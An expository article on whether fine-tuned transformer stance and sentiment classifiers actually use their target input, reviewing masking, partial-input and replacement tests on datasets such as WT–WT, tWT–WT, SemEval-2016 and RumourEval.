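# Do fine-tuned transformer classifiers use the target they are given? Masking experiments and the evidence from attention

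## How a classifier receives its target, and three ways to test whether it uses it

Stance detection means deciding whether a text's author is for, against or neutral towards a target, which may be a politician, an organisation, a policy or a claim. The target is a separate input, and the text need not mention it. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gives the example "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup." If the target is Donald Trump, Bush's rival for the Republican nomination, the tweet's author is probably against the target. *Detecting Stance in Tweets And Analyzing its Interaction with Sentiment* (Sobhani, Mohammad and Kiritchenko) pairs the same words with Bush as the target, and the label becomes "in favour". The tweet is a target-dependent example, meaning that the text alone is not enough to determine the correct label.

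Reviews raise the same problem. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, the target is an aspect of the thing reviewed, such as the food or the service, and the classifier must decide whether the text is positive, negative or neutral about that aspect. *Task Description*, the organisers' page for a 2014 contest on such data, includes the sentence "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great", which is negative about the fajitas and positive about the salads.

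Many classifiers for both tasks are fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. A correct label doesn't show that such a classifier used the target, because the text alone might have produced the same output. Researchers have mostly tested this by hiding the target. Accuracy then often falls by only a few points, and Garg and Caragea (2024), in *Stanceformer*, take such small drops as a sign that the model pays little attention to targets. Whether a small drop supports that conclusion depends on what the experimenter hid and from which model.

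### From two inputs to one label

BERT is a transformer, a type of neural network. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it on books and Wikipedia before giving it any particular task. This pre-training had two parts. BERT had to predict hidden tokens, and it had to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source document. Because of the second part, BERT already has a format for paired inputs.

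A program first cuts the text and the target into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It then lays them out in a single sequence:

CLS – text – SEP – target – SEP

CLS is a token that starts every input, and SEP is a separator. In the running example, the tweet fills the first slot and "Donald Trump" fills the second. Each token enters the network as a vector of 768 numbers (in the smaller of the two original models). This vector is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token, one for its position and one for its slot. The word "Bush" therefore starts out with a different vector in the tweet than in the target slot.

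*Utilizing BERT for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis via Constructing Auxiliary Sentence* (2019) brought the layout to sentiment analysis by treating the task as sentence-pair classification. In *Adapt or Get Left Behind*, Rietzler, Stabinger and colleagues (2019) put the aspect term in the second slot, and Garg and Caragea do the same with the stance target. The layout is still in use, for example in *Aspect-Based Sentiment Evolution and its Correlation with Review Rounds* (2026), which applies it to peer reviewers' comments.

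The vectors then pass through twelve layers. Each layer has a self-attention step, which moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, which transforms each position separately. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define the attention step as

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are matrices with one row per token, which the network computes by multiplying the current token vectors by three learned matrices. Row i of Q is token i's query, row j of K is token j's key, and row j of V is token j's value, the content that token j can pass on. QKᵀ is the product of Q and K with K's rows and columns exchanged. Its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of token i's query and token j's key, which scores how well they match. The number d is the length of a query or key vector, 64 in the smaller BERT. Dot products of longer vectors tend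 to be larger. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. Dividing by √d offsets this, since very large scores would push the softmax into a region where training hardly changes the weights.

The softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

The result for token i is the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. The attention weight aᵢⱼ is the share that token j receives when the network updates token i. One attention head performs this computation. The smaller BERT has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers, each with its own matrices, so one tweet and its target produce 144 tables of attention weights. Each layer combines the outputs of its heads and adds them to its input vectors. Attention in BERT runs in both directions, so from the first layer onward tweet tokens can draw on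 target tokens and vice versa.

After the last layer only one vector goes on to the classification head: the one at the CLS position, here h. The head computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix with one row per label, b holds one number per label, and p contains the probabilities of the labels. The classifier outputs the most probable one. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights, adds a new W and b, and adjusts all of them together so that the correct labels of the training examples become more probable. Nothing in this procedure refers to the target as such. If the words of the text already predict most of the training labels, a solution that hardly involves the second slot may do about as well as one that does.

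### Two copies of the target

Rietzler and colleagues define the aspect term as a stretch of the sentence itself, and the contest data mark each term by its character positions. The word "fajitas" therefore appears twice in the input, once in the review and once in the appended slot. Blanking the slot leaves the word in the review but removes the indication of which aspect to classify. That matters when a sentence praises one dish and criticizes another, but in "I loved their fajitas", which has a single aspect, the slot adds almost no information. If the experimenter instead blanks the word in the review, the slot still names fajitas. When the review says the customer hated the blanked dish and liked another dish that it names, a reader could work out by elimination that the hated dish is the fajitas.

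Unlike an aspect term, an aspect category need not be named in the sentence. "The restaurant was too expensive" is negative about price but doesn't contain the word "price", so the category's name appears only in the target slot.

Only some texts in stance data contain their target. The Bush tweet contains its target when the target is Bush, but not when it is Trump. Sobhani and colleagues found that about 30% of the examples with Hillary Clinton as target contain neither of her names, and that about 65% of those on the legalisation of abortion contain none of the terms "abortion", "pro-life" and "pro-choice". Even when a text doesn't contain its target, the topic can reveal it. Mohammad and colleagues collected their tweets by searching for hashtags tied to each target, so a tweet in their data about the rights of pregnant women very probably belongs to the abortion target. A classifier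 with an empty target slot could therefore infer the missing target from the text.

### Three test designs

Suppose the dataset pairs the Bush tweet with the target Trump, and the correct label is "against". There are three common ways to remove the target.

| Test | Input during training | Input during testing | What the outcome is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-input model | Tweets only | The tweet | Whether the texts predict the labels |
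| Test-time masking | Tweets with targets | The tweet with an empty target slot | Whether this model's output depends on having the target |
| Replacement test | Tweets with targets | The tweet with "Jeb Bush" in the target slot | Whether this model's output depends on which target it has |

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) lists four steps for the partial-input model: choose the part of the input to keep, strip the rest from every training and test example, train a new model from scratch, and test it on the stripped test set. With BERT, "from scratch" usually means fine-tuning again from the pre-trained weights. The new model has to label the Bush tweet from its words alone. If it outputs "against", that may be because most training tweets with similar wording had that label. High accuracy over the whole test set shows that a model can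 label much of the dataset correctly without the targets.

This result is not direct evidence about the ordinary classifier, which was not tested in the experiment. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, make this argument for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A strong result from a model given only part of the input shows that a model given all of it could ignore the rest, but not whether it does. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, make the same distinction for language models that look for the faulty step in the logs of AI agents. Finding that a surface cue predicts the label shows that the cue exists, but one has to alter the cue to learn whether a model uses it.

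Poor performance on partial input also doesn't show that a model given the full input understands it. Feng and colleagues constructed a dataset with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, so that the two together determine the label but neither alone predicts it better than chance. A model given both needs only to memorise nine pairs of code words, which it could do without understanding the sentences. Similarly, if no text-only model does well on a stance dataset, a classifier that does must use the target, but it may do so through a similar shortcut.

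Test-time masking takes a classifier trained in the ordinary way, keeps its weights fixed, and hides the target only during testing. *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?* (Li and Scarton, 2023) studies replies to rumours, treats the tweet that started the rumour as the target, and replaces that tweet with a white space. Other experiments use BERT's mask token or delete the target's words. The comparison tests the trained model itself, because the outputs with and without the target come from the same weights. If the model labels the Bush tweet "against" both when the target is "Donald Trump" and when the target is hidden, the name was not necessary for that label.

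If emptying the target slot changes the output, the cause may be that removing words at test time gives the model an unfamiliar input. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) examines this problem. If the output stays the same, that may be a coincidence. Perhaps the classifier uses the target to reach "against" when the slot contains "Donald Trump", but also produces "against" whenever the slot is empty. In that case, a different name might have changed the output.

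The replacement test deals with this by putting another well-formed target in the slot. Li and Scarton swap in the source tweet of a different rumour. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automate the test for a range of tasks with paired inputs. They draw the replacement at random from the same data, assuming that two halves paired this way will be unrelated and should therefore get a known label ("neutral" in language inference, for instance). They keep only the examples for which the model first predicted some other label, draw five replacements for each, and count how often the prediction changes. Srikanth and Rudinger instead rewrite one half by hand so that the correct label reverses, and leave the other half unchanged. This takes far more work, but people have checked the correct labels of the resulting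 inputs.

The correct label after a swap depends on the replacement target. If "Jeb Bush" replaces "Donald Trump", the correct label for the tweet changes from "against" to "in favour", and a classifier that uses the target properly should change its prediction to match. With "legalisation of abortion", the correct label is "neither", because the tweet gives no clue about that topic. With the name of another Republican rival, the correct label is still "against", so the prediction should stay the same. A raw count of unchanged predictions would wrongly treat that last case as a failure to use the target. Xu and Gao also point out that a model can depend on a cue without following it. For example, if a classifier changes from "against" to "neither" when Bush replaces Trump, its prediction depends on the target but is still wrong.

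### Reliance, accuracy and attention weight

Test-time masking and the replacement test both try to measure reliance: how far a trained model's output changes when one input changes and the rest stays fixed. If f(x, t) is the set of label probabilities that the model computes from text x and target t, then its reliance on the target for this example is the distance between f(x, t) and f(x, t′), where t′ is the replacement or the blank. Over a whole dataset, one can average the distances or, more simply, count the examples whose most probable label changes. The count is coarser because it misses cases where the target clearly matters but the label stays the same, as when the probability of "against" falls from 0.95 to 0.55. Elazar and colleagues describe reliance as the causal effect of one input on the model. Like any causal effect, it depends on what is being compared, so reliance measured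 with a blank may differ from reliance measured with a rival's name.

A drop in accuracy is a poor measure of how much a classifier relies on the target, because accuracy counts only correct predictions, and changes from right to wrong cancel changes from wrong to right. In an invented example, a classifier labels 70 of 100 tweets correctly, and 67 once the experimenter hides the targets. That drop could reflect as few as 3 changed predictions, all from right to wrong, or as many as 63, if 33 went from right to wrong and all 30 wrong ones became right. Xu and Gao use the same arithmetic to compare two systems, where the difference in accuracy equals gains minus losses and a small difference can hide many of both.

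The result also depends on how many test examples are target-dependent. If only five in a hundred are, a classifier that uses the target perfectly on those five and predicts the label from the text alone on the other ninety-five can lose at most five points without the target. A classifier that makes little use of targets anywhere would show a similar drop, so the target-dependent examples have to be examined separately to distinguish the two.

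An attention weight is a number inside one head, and it can differ from how much the model relies on a token. Token j passes the product aᵢⱼvⱼ to token i, so a large weight on a value close to zero passes on very little, and later layers may discard what does arrive. The model can also rely on a token that has a small weight. The CLS position may give almost no weight to "Donald Trump" in the last layer and still carry information about him, because the tokens of the tweet took in information from his name several layers earlier and CLS then took it from them. Saying that a model "pays little attention to the target" can therefore mean either that the weights on the target's tokens are small or that the output would be much the same with another target. A single run of the model is enough to check the first claim, but the second needs at least two runs, with the same text and different targets.

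## Tweet classifiers trained without the stance target

In *tWT–WT*, Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021) ran the partial-input test on six sets of English tweets, one of which also contains Reddit posts. For each set they fine-tuned BERT twice, once on the tweets with their targets and once on the tweets alone. Both versions started from weights pre-trained on tweets, so the only planned difference was whether a target followed the tweet in the input. The two versions scored within 0.03 of each other in all but one comparison, and the version without the target sometimes scored higher.

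### Six datasets, two classifiers each

The largest of the six is WT–WT, which Conforti, Berndt and colleagues (2020) presented in *Will-They-Won't-They*. It contains 51,284 tweets about five proposed company mergers, four in health care and one in entertainment (Disney and 21st Century Fox). The target is a merger, given as the names of the two companies, and stance is about whether the merger will happen, not whether the user approves of it. A tweet supports the merger if it states that the companies will merge and refutes it if it expresses doubt that they will. It can also comment on the merger without doing either, or be unrelated to it. A user who wrote that cancer patients would suffer if CVS bought Aetna was commenting, because the user gave no view on whether the purchase would happen.

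The stance of some of these tweets clearly depends on the target. For example, "Merger hopes for Aetna-Humana remain, Anthem-Cigna not so much" supports the first merger and refutes the second.

Kaushal and colleagues trained the classifiers on three of the four health mergers and tested them on the fourth, repeating this until each merger had been the test set. They scored the classifiers by macro-F1. The F1 score for each label is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of examples assigned the label that are correct) and recall (the share of examples belonging to the label that the classifier finds). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

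Averaged over the four health mergers, BERT scored 0.720 both with and without the target, compared with a human score of 0.736. Without the target, BERT scored higher than the human on two mergers (0.745 against 0.744 for Anthem–Cigna and 0.759 against 0.737 for Aetna–Humana). Conforti and colleagues obtained the human scores by having one additional expert label a random sample of 3,000 tweets and comparing those labels with the existing ones. The scores therefore measure how well one expert agrees with the others, and a model trained on the others' labels can exceed the human scores without being better at identifying stance.

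When trained on all four health mergers and tested on the Disney–Fox merger, BERT had a macro-F1 of 0.433 with the target and 0.347 without it. The overlap between the health mergers may explain why the target helped only here. Aetna and Cigna each take part in two of them, so a classifier trained on three has always seen one of the companies in the fourth. Disney and Fox are new to the classifier, but if it is given the target, it can at least match the company names against those in the tweet. However, a few hundred tweets could account for the whole difference. Macro-F1 is averaged over four labels, so it rises by 0.086 if the F1 for one label rises by about 0.34 and the others stay the same, and only 378 Disney–Fox tweets, about 2%, have the label "refute".

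The other five datasets are smaller. SemEval-2016, by Mohammad and colleagues, is named after the contest that used it. Another dataset covers pairs of politicians in the 2016 US election. Two come from the RumourEval contests, where the target of each reply is the rumour it responds to, and the last is about the encryption debate.

| Dataset | Accuracy with target | Accuracy without | Macro-F1 with target | Macro-F1 without | Accuracy of always giving the commonest label |
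|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | 0.738 | 0.708 | 0.695 | 0.675 | 0.572 |
| Pairs of politicians | 0.691 | 0.675 | 0.657 | 0.654 | 0.419 |
| RumourEval 2017 | 0.769 | 0.783 | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.742 |
| RumourEval 2019 | 0.836 | 0.840 | 0.604 | 0.577 | 0.808 |
| Encryption | 0.907 | 0.916 | 0.755 | 0.778 | 0.863 |

High accuracy means little in the last three rows. In RumourEval 2017, 74% of the test examples have the same label, so always predicting that label would give an accuracy only four points below 0.783.

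The encryption dataset has a single target, so the target slot contains the same words for every tweet and carries no information. Macro-F1 is still 0.023 higher without it. Apparently two training runs can differ by that much for reasons unrelated to the target, and the macro-F1 gap on SemEval-2016 is only 0.020.

In the politician data, each tweet has two labels, one for each member of a pair such as Clinton and Trump, and Kaushal and colleagues trained a separate model for each position in the pair. Training on only one position gives a model some information about the target, even when the target is left out of its input, so this comparison probably understates how much the target helps.

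### Words, sentiment and single labels

To find out how a classifier could do so well on the tweet alone, Kaushal and colleagues looked for words in WT–WT that go with particular labels. Their measure was pointwise mutual information,

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) p(label) ) ]

which is positive when the word and the label occur together more often than they would by chance. They took the procedure from work on language inference, where models also score well without the premise. The top words for "support" include "approves" and "billion", and those for "refute" include "blocked" and "sues". "Billion" appears in 26.2% of the supporting tweets and "block" in 21.8% of the refuting ones. "Healthcare" and "merger" mark comments, while "stocks" and "agreement" mark unrelated tweets.

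Kaushal and colleagues call these cues spurious, which describes "billion" better than "blocked". If a tweet reports that a court blocked a merger, a human reader would also take the verb as the main evidence. The reader would need the target only to check that the tweet is about the right merger, and in WT–WT it nearly always is.

They also scored each tweet's sentiment from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) with a separate model trained on film reviews. The averages were 0.237 for "support", 0.657 for "refute", 0.492 for "comment" and 0.485 for "unrelated". On this scale, tweets that predict a merger are negative on average and tweets that doubt it are positive, which is odd enough to suggest that the scale is printed backwards. A classifier could use the difference in either direction. The "support" and "refute" averages differ by 0.42, with standard deviations of about 0.29 and 0.24 (variances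 of 0.087 and 0.056), so sentiment separates the two labels fairly well but with plenty of overlap.

The other datasets have similar cues. In RumourEval 2019, more than 75% of the posts that query a rumour contain a question mark, compared with 11% of the rest. Sentiment is a weaker guide to stance on SemEval-2016. Mohammad and colleagues mapped the human sentiment labels directly to stance, choosing the best mapping for each target, and scored 57.2 on the contest's measure (the average F1 for "in favour" and "against", times 100). A simple classifier using short sequences of words and characters scored 69.0.

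These cues can be enough because the same tweet rarely appears with different targets and different labels. Tweets labelled for more than one target make up 2% of WT–WT, 0.9% of the politician data and none of the other four sets. A classifier that sees only the tweet must give the same answer each time, so it gets at least one of two conflicting labels wrong, but at 2% this lowers its score by only about two points. The share of target-dependent examples may well be larger than 2%, because a tweet can depend on its target even if the dataset pairs it with only one. For example, the tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate is target-dependent even if a dataset pairs it only with Trump.

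### Rebuilding WT–WT so that the tweet is not enough

Kaushal and colleagues then made a new dataset, tWT–WT (the first "t" is for "targeted"), by adding examples to WT–WT in three steps.

1. They gave every merger a negated twin, a target meaning that the merger will not happen. Each tweet labelled "support" or "refute" for a merger appears again with the negated target and the opposite label.
2. They paired tweets with the wrong merger. If a tweet had a label for one merger only, and that label was not "unrelated", they added a copy with a different merger and the label "unrelated".
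3. They copied a random 50% of the "comment" examples and 75% of the "unrelated" ones to the negated target, keeping the label, so that the negated targets would have a similar mix of labels.

A tweet reporting that a judge rejected Aetna's bid for Humana now appears at least three times. It refutes the Aetna–Humana merger, supports the negated version, and is unrelated to another merger, such as Disney–Fox. A classifier that isn't given the target can be right on only one of these. The second step assumes that a tweet labelled for one merger isn't also about another. Kaushal and colleagues say the way WT–WT was collected guarantees this, presumably because a tweet about two mergers would have turned up in the searches for both.

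The resulting dataset has 111,596 examples, with "support", "refute", "comment" and "unrelated" in a ratio of roughly 1:1:3:5. On the health mergers, BERT scored 0.510 with the target and 0.264 without it, where random guessing gives 0.222. The published table labels these numbers as weighted averages, but they are the unweighted averages over the four mergers, as shown on the dataset's web page, *Targeted-WTWT*. On Disney–Fox, BERT scored 0.365 with the target and 0.163 without it.

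Kaushal and colleagues used tweet-trained weights for the classifier without the target, but ordinary BERT weights for the one with it, because the tweet-trained weights gave unstable results when the target was present. The 25-point gap therefore reflects a difference in starting weights as well as in input. If training on tweets helps with tweets, as they argue, the weights favoured the classifier without the target, and the target adds more than 25 points.

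These scores show that a fine-tuned BERT can learn to use the target when the labels require it, but not whether the classifier trained on the original WT–WT used it, because Kaushal and colleagues trained new classifiers for the new data. Running the old classifier on the mismatched pairs would have been a replacement test. The score of 0.510 also may not reflect much understanding, since a classifier could get many tWT–WT pairs right by checking whether the company names in the target also occur in the tweet, and by learning to swap "support" and "refute" when the target is negated.

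The way a network combines its inputs also seems to matter. SiamNet encodes the tweet and the target separately and compares them only at the end. It did best of eleven models when Conforti and colleagues first tested WT–WT, but even with features from BERT it scored only 0.312 on tWT–WT.

### Four explanations for a small gap

A classifier trained without the target might do almost as well as one trained with it for at least four reasons: the label can be guessed from the text, the target can be inferred from the text, the predictions that change are corrected about as often as they are made wrong, or the model trained with the target does not use it. Several of these can be true at once.

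In much of WT–WT, the label can be guessed from the text without the target. Conforti and colleagues give the example of a tweet announcing an agreement between Aetna and a group of physicians, labelled "unrelated" to the CVS–Aetna merger. The tweet mentions no merger, so a person could also label it without knowing which merger was the target. A classifier trained on such examples may still use the target, but its accuracy cannot show whether it does.

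In other cases the label does depend on the target, but the target is recoverable from the text. Mohammad and colleagues point out that the tweet about the rights of pregnant women, which is in favour of the legalisation of abortion, would be "against" if the target were the pro-life movement. Their dataset never uses that target, so the tweet's topic is enough to identify the target.

In the SemEval test set, most tweets about climate change are "in favour" and most tweets about the other four targets are "against". A classifier that read only the target, and always predicted that target's most common label in the training data, would be right on 827 of the 1,249 test tweets, or 66%. BERT gets 71% from the tweet alone and 74% from the tweet and target together. The target is therefore informative here, but most of the information it provides is already in the tweet.

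Keyword searches tend to produce data like this. Conforti and colleagues searched for tweets that named both companies, or one company and terms specific to the merger. For *Mawqif-XT* (2026), Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues collected Arabic tweets about electric cars by searching for spellings of "electric car" and "electric cars". In the dataset from *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026), 80.5% of the targets are explicit in the text.

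For a model that ignores the target, the clearest case is TAN, a stance classifier from 2017 that its designers built specifically to use the target. It is older than BERT and has a simpler kind of attention, with one weight for each word of the tweet. Ghosh, Singhania and colleagues (2020), in *Stance Detection in Web and Social Media*, proved that these weights cannot depend on the target. TAN joins the vector xₜ of each word to the vector z of the target and computes a score from the joined vector by a linear formula. Such a formula splits into a part for the word and a part for the target:

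sₜ = w·xₜ + u·z + c

The softmax then turns the scores into weights:

aₜ = exp(w·xₜ + u·z + c) / Σᵢ exp(w·xᵢ + u·z + c) = exp(w·xₜ) / Σᵢ exp(w·xᵢ)

The target adds the same amount, u·z, to every word's attention score, so the factor exp(u·z + c) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator of the softmax, and cancels. The attention weights are therefore the same for every target. BERT doesn't have this problem because its scores are products of queries and keys, and because the target's tokens also contribute their own value vectors to the output.

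Ghosh and colleagues also retrained TAN without the target. Its score went from 0.690 to 0.692 on SemEval-2016 and from 0.586 to 0.589 on a set of texts about health claims. These small differences are weak evidence about whether TAN uses the target. The settings differ from topic to topic, which suggests that each topic had its own model. If so, the target never varied within a model's data, and no architecture could have gained from it. Kaushal and colleagues provide better evidence from tWT–WT, where targets do vary. TAN with BERT features scored 0.258 there, about the same as the 0.264 that BERT scored without the target.

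Scores on individual health topics can be noisy. On hormone replacement therapy, which has 74 test texts, TAN scored 0.347 and its version without the target scored 0.569. The two models can compute exactly the same functions of the text, so the 22-point difference must come from chance variation in training.

### How much a small gap can hide

The two accuracies alone set limits on how many changed predictions may be cancelling out. Suppose two classifiers have accuracies a and b. Their predictions differ wherever exactly one of them is right, and that happens on at least |a − b| of the examples. They agree wherever both are right. If a + b is at least 1, both must be right on at least a + b − 1 of the examples, which leaves at most

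1 − (a + b − 1) = 2 − a − b

on which they can differ. For SemEval-2016, a is 0.738 and b is 0.708, so the two classifiers differ on somewhere between 3% and 55% of the test set, or between about 38 and 692 tweets. At the upper end, both would be right on 44.6% of the tweets, only the classifier with the target on 29.2%, and only the one without it on 26.2%.

Counting the differing predictions would narrow this range, but the count would need a control, because training involves chance and even two classifiers trained on identical inputs disagree on some tweets. Hiding the target from a single trained model avoids that problem. Garg and Caragea did this on the same SemEval data and saw drops of less than two points.

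The limit set by the share of target-dependent examples is tighter once lucky guesses count. Suppose 10% of the examples need the target, and a classifier without it gets a third of those right by guessing among three labels. Perfect use of the target is then worth only

0.10 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.067

or 6.7 points. More generally the gain is q(u − g), where q is the share of examples that need the target, u the share of those that the classifier gets right with it, and g the share it gets right without it. If g is a third, the three-point gap on SemEval-2016 could mean perfect use of the target on 4.5% of the tweets. It could equally mean 63% right on a tenth of them, or 43% right on three tenths, which is hardly better than guessing.

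A classifier is most likely to need the target when a tweet's opinion is about something else, as in the Bush tweet when the target is Trump. Mohammad and colleagues found that 34% of the SemEval tweets are of this kind. Their classifier scored 43.0 on these tweets and 75.0 on tweets with an opinion about the target. It uses the target only through a separate model for each target and a feature recording whether the tweet names it. Comparing BERT with and without the target on these tweets alone would be a better test of whether it uses the target than the three-point difference over the whole test set.

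### What target descriptions add in 2026 systems

Recent work on stance has instead mostly tested whether a model does better when it gets more information about the target than just its name. The models are often large language models given written instructions rather than fine-tuned for the task.

In *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) gave four such models a short description of each target, generated by another model. On SemEval-2016 the description raised macro-F1 by an average of 5.10 points when the prompt contained no labelled examples and by 3.95 when it contained ten. On WT–WT the gains were 3.51 and 0.20, but the second had a spread of 5.94 across models, so it may not be a real gain. Beck and colleagues call target descriptions consistently helpful, though on their new set of German tweets about Covid measures the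 average without labelled examples fell by 0.35. They also cite experiments by Nguyen and Kim (2025) in which excerpts from Wikipedia or web searches lowered macro-F1 by up to 27.9 points, as models tended to adopt the stance of the excerpt.

The StanceEval-2026 contest tested Arabic stance classifiers on targets that did not occur in the training data. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) reports the average F1 for "in favour" and "against". The best system scored 0.940 on two wholly new targets, electric cars and a school calendar with three terms, and 0.899 on women driving, which is related to a target in the training data. The best BERT-style baselines, which received tweet and target as a pair, scored 0.722 and 0.659 respectively. The organisers think that systems which joined tweet and target did poorly when the tweet never named the target, and their examples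 include complaints about power grids and battery costs that don't mention electric cars. This seems inconsistent with their collection method, which searched for the words "electric car". They describe their error analysis as plausible explanations, without a systematic count.

In *Thakaa at StanceEval-2026*, Alamr, Alqaeri and Aldahlawi (2026) directly measured the effect of a target description. They used a language model to write one neutral, factual description per target and put it before every tweet about that target. On the three targets in the contest's training data, the average score of Gemma-4-31B-IT rose by 0.39 points, from 86.54 to 86.93. The score rose by 1.30 points for women's empowerment and 0.03 for the Covid-19 vaccine, and fell by 0.17 for digital transformation. They give no confidence interval for the average.

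The 0.39 points measure the effect of the description, not the value of the target, since the model had the target's name in both conditions and a model of this size presumably knows what a Covid-19 vaccine is. The same is true of the gains that Beck and colleagues found.

Labelled examples about the same target helped much more. In a separate test on tweets about women driving, Alamr and colleagues scored 71.57 with no examples, 73.10 with nine examples about other targets and 81.84 with nine about women driving. The difference between the two sets of examples was 8.74 points (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 13.38). Examples about the target show the model which arguments go with which side, but they also show where the annotators drew the line between a stance and none, so the gain does not come only from knowing the target.

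## Masking and swapping the source tweet in rumour classifiers

Kaushal and colleagues compared classifiers trained with and without the target. Li and Scarton made the same comparison for replies to rumours on Twitter, and also changed the target given to a trained classifier. Their data come from RumourEval 2019, where each conversation starts with a source tweet about a rumour. This tweet is the target, and each reply supports the rumour, denies it, queries it or just comments. The training rumours spread during breaking news, such as the Germanwings plane crash and a shooting in Ottawa. The test rumours are about natural disasters, so none of them appear in the fine-tuning data.

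### Which replies need the source tweet

Two annotators read the replies without seeing the source tweets. They covered every reply labelled "support", "deny" or "query" in the validation and test sets, plus 50 random comments from each. For each reply, they guessed the stance and said whether they needed the source tweet to infer it. If the guess was wrong, Li and Scarton counted the reply as target-dependent even if the annotator had said the source wasn't needed.

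In the test set, 66 of the denials (72%) were target-independent. Replies such as "Fake news" and "This is false" deny whatever they respond to. The target-independent replies also included 17 queries (30%) and 12 supporting replies (13%), but none of the sampled comments. Most of these supporting replies were retweets and quote tweets, which include their own context. Some queries, such as "blood clot?", were target-dependent only because they were too short to interpret.

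Li and Scarton report 72.5% agreement between the annotators and a Cohen's kappa of 0.565. Kappa corrects the observed agreement pₒ for the agreement pₑ expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The two figures can't both describe a yes-or-no answer, because with two options and 72.5% agreement, kappa is at most about 0.49. They probably describe a choice among more options, perhaps the stance labels, so it is unclear how well the annotators agreed about whether the source was needed.

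### Scores with and without the source

Li and Scarton fine-tuned BERTweet, a BERT-style model pre-trained on English tweets, once on replies alone and once on replies with their source tweets. They scored both versions by weighted F2. For one label with precision P and recall R,

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

which counts recall more heavily than precision. The weighted average then favours "support" and "deny", the labels that help most in judging whether a rumour is true.

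BERTweet scored 0.477 without the source tweet and 0.435 with it. Most of the difference comes from the target-independent replies, where adding the source lowered the score from 0.749 to 0.635. On target-dependent replies, the score fell from 0.346 to 0.329. The source may therefore have done harm mainly where it wasn't needed, by giving the classifier extra text that could mislead it. Among target-dependent replies, adding the source slightly raised F2 for supporting replies (from 0.294 to 0.313) and lowered it for denials (from 0.206 to 0.167).

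Older systems that read the whole conversation did no better. Li and Scarton tested four, and three of them misclassified every target-dependent supporting or denying reply that BERTweet had missed when it was given only the reply text.

A version of the language model LLaMA, given the task with no training on stance labels, scored 0.419 with the source and 0.256 without it. The annotators had recognised target-independent denials from the reply alone, but the model's F2 on these denials fell from 0.714 to 0.093 when the source was missing, so whether a person needs the source is evidently a poor guide to whether a model uses it.

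### Blanking and exchanging the source

Li and Scarton next tested the BERTweet classifier trained with source tweets, without retraining it. They replaced each source tweet first with a white space and then with the source tweet of a different rumour. The table gives the percentage of predictions that stayed the same.

| New source | Replies | Support | Deny | Query | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
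| Blank | Target-dependent | 40.3 | 69.9 | 98.7 | 85.7 |
| Blank | Target-independent | 43.0 | 90.8 | 98.7 | 89.0 |
| Another rumour's | Target-dependent | 54.1 | 82.9 | 93.6 | 90.9 |
| Another rumour's | Target-independent | 57.7 | 94.9 | 97.3 | 83.1 |

The columns probably refer to the labels BERTweet gave with the original source, rather than the correct labels. The table has figures for target-independent comments, but the annotators found none.

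These percentages measure reliance on the source tweet more directly than the scores do, because every figure in the table would be 100 for a classifier that ignored the source. Blanking the source changed about 60% of BERTweet's target-dependent "support" predictions, although the scores of 0.435 and 0.477 alone might suggest that the source plays no useful part in the model's predictions.

Li and Scarton conclude that classifiers trained with the source may be overfitting to the replies and behaving like classifiers that are not given it. The results for queries and comments fit this conclusion, but those labels should change little anyway, because a question remains a question under another rumour and a reply unrelated to the rumour counts as a comment. The target-dependent supports and denials are more informative. If the source comes from another rumour, these replies become irrelevant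 to it, and a classifier that used the source properly would relabel nearly all of them as comments. BERTweet changed its labels for 46% of the supports and 17% of the denials, so it relies on the source much less than the task requires, and only a little for denials.

BERTweet also relied on the source more for target-dependent denials than for target-independent ones, as it should. With a blank source, it changed its label for 30% of the target-dependent denials and 9% of the target-independent ones. With another rumour's source, it changed 17% and 5%. Supports show almost no such difference. One possible reason is that the classifier labels a reply "support" when its words overlap with the source, as they do in a retweet, and so depends on the source even when a reader wouldn't. The figures for supports are also uncertain because the test set has only 95 target-independent replies, 66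 of which are denials.

To make a classifier use the source more, Li and Scarton combined a reply-only classifier with one that takes both texts as input. The second classifier encodes the texts separately and then computes attention from the reply to the source. During training, each example is weighted by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the reply-only classifier assigns to the correct label, so replies that are hard to label without the source get the most weight. The combination scored 0.510. On target-dependent supports it scored 0.399, compared with 0.313 for BERTweet with the source, but on target-dependent denials it scored only 0.211, barely above the reply-only classifier's 0.206.

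### What a blank source can do by itself

Blanking the source changed more support and denial predictions than swapping it did, even though a source from another rumour gives no more information about the correct source than a blank does. BERTweet was fine-tuned without any empty sources, so part of the effect may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the tweet's content.

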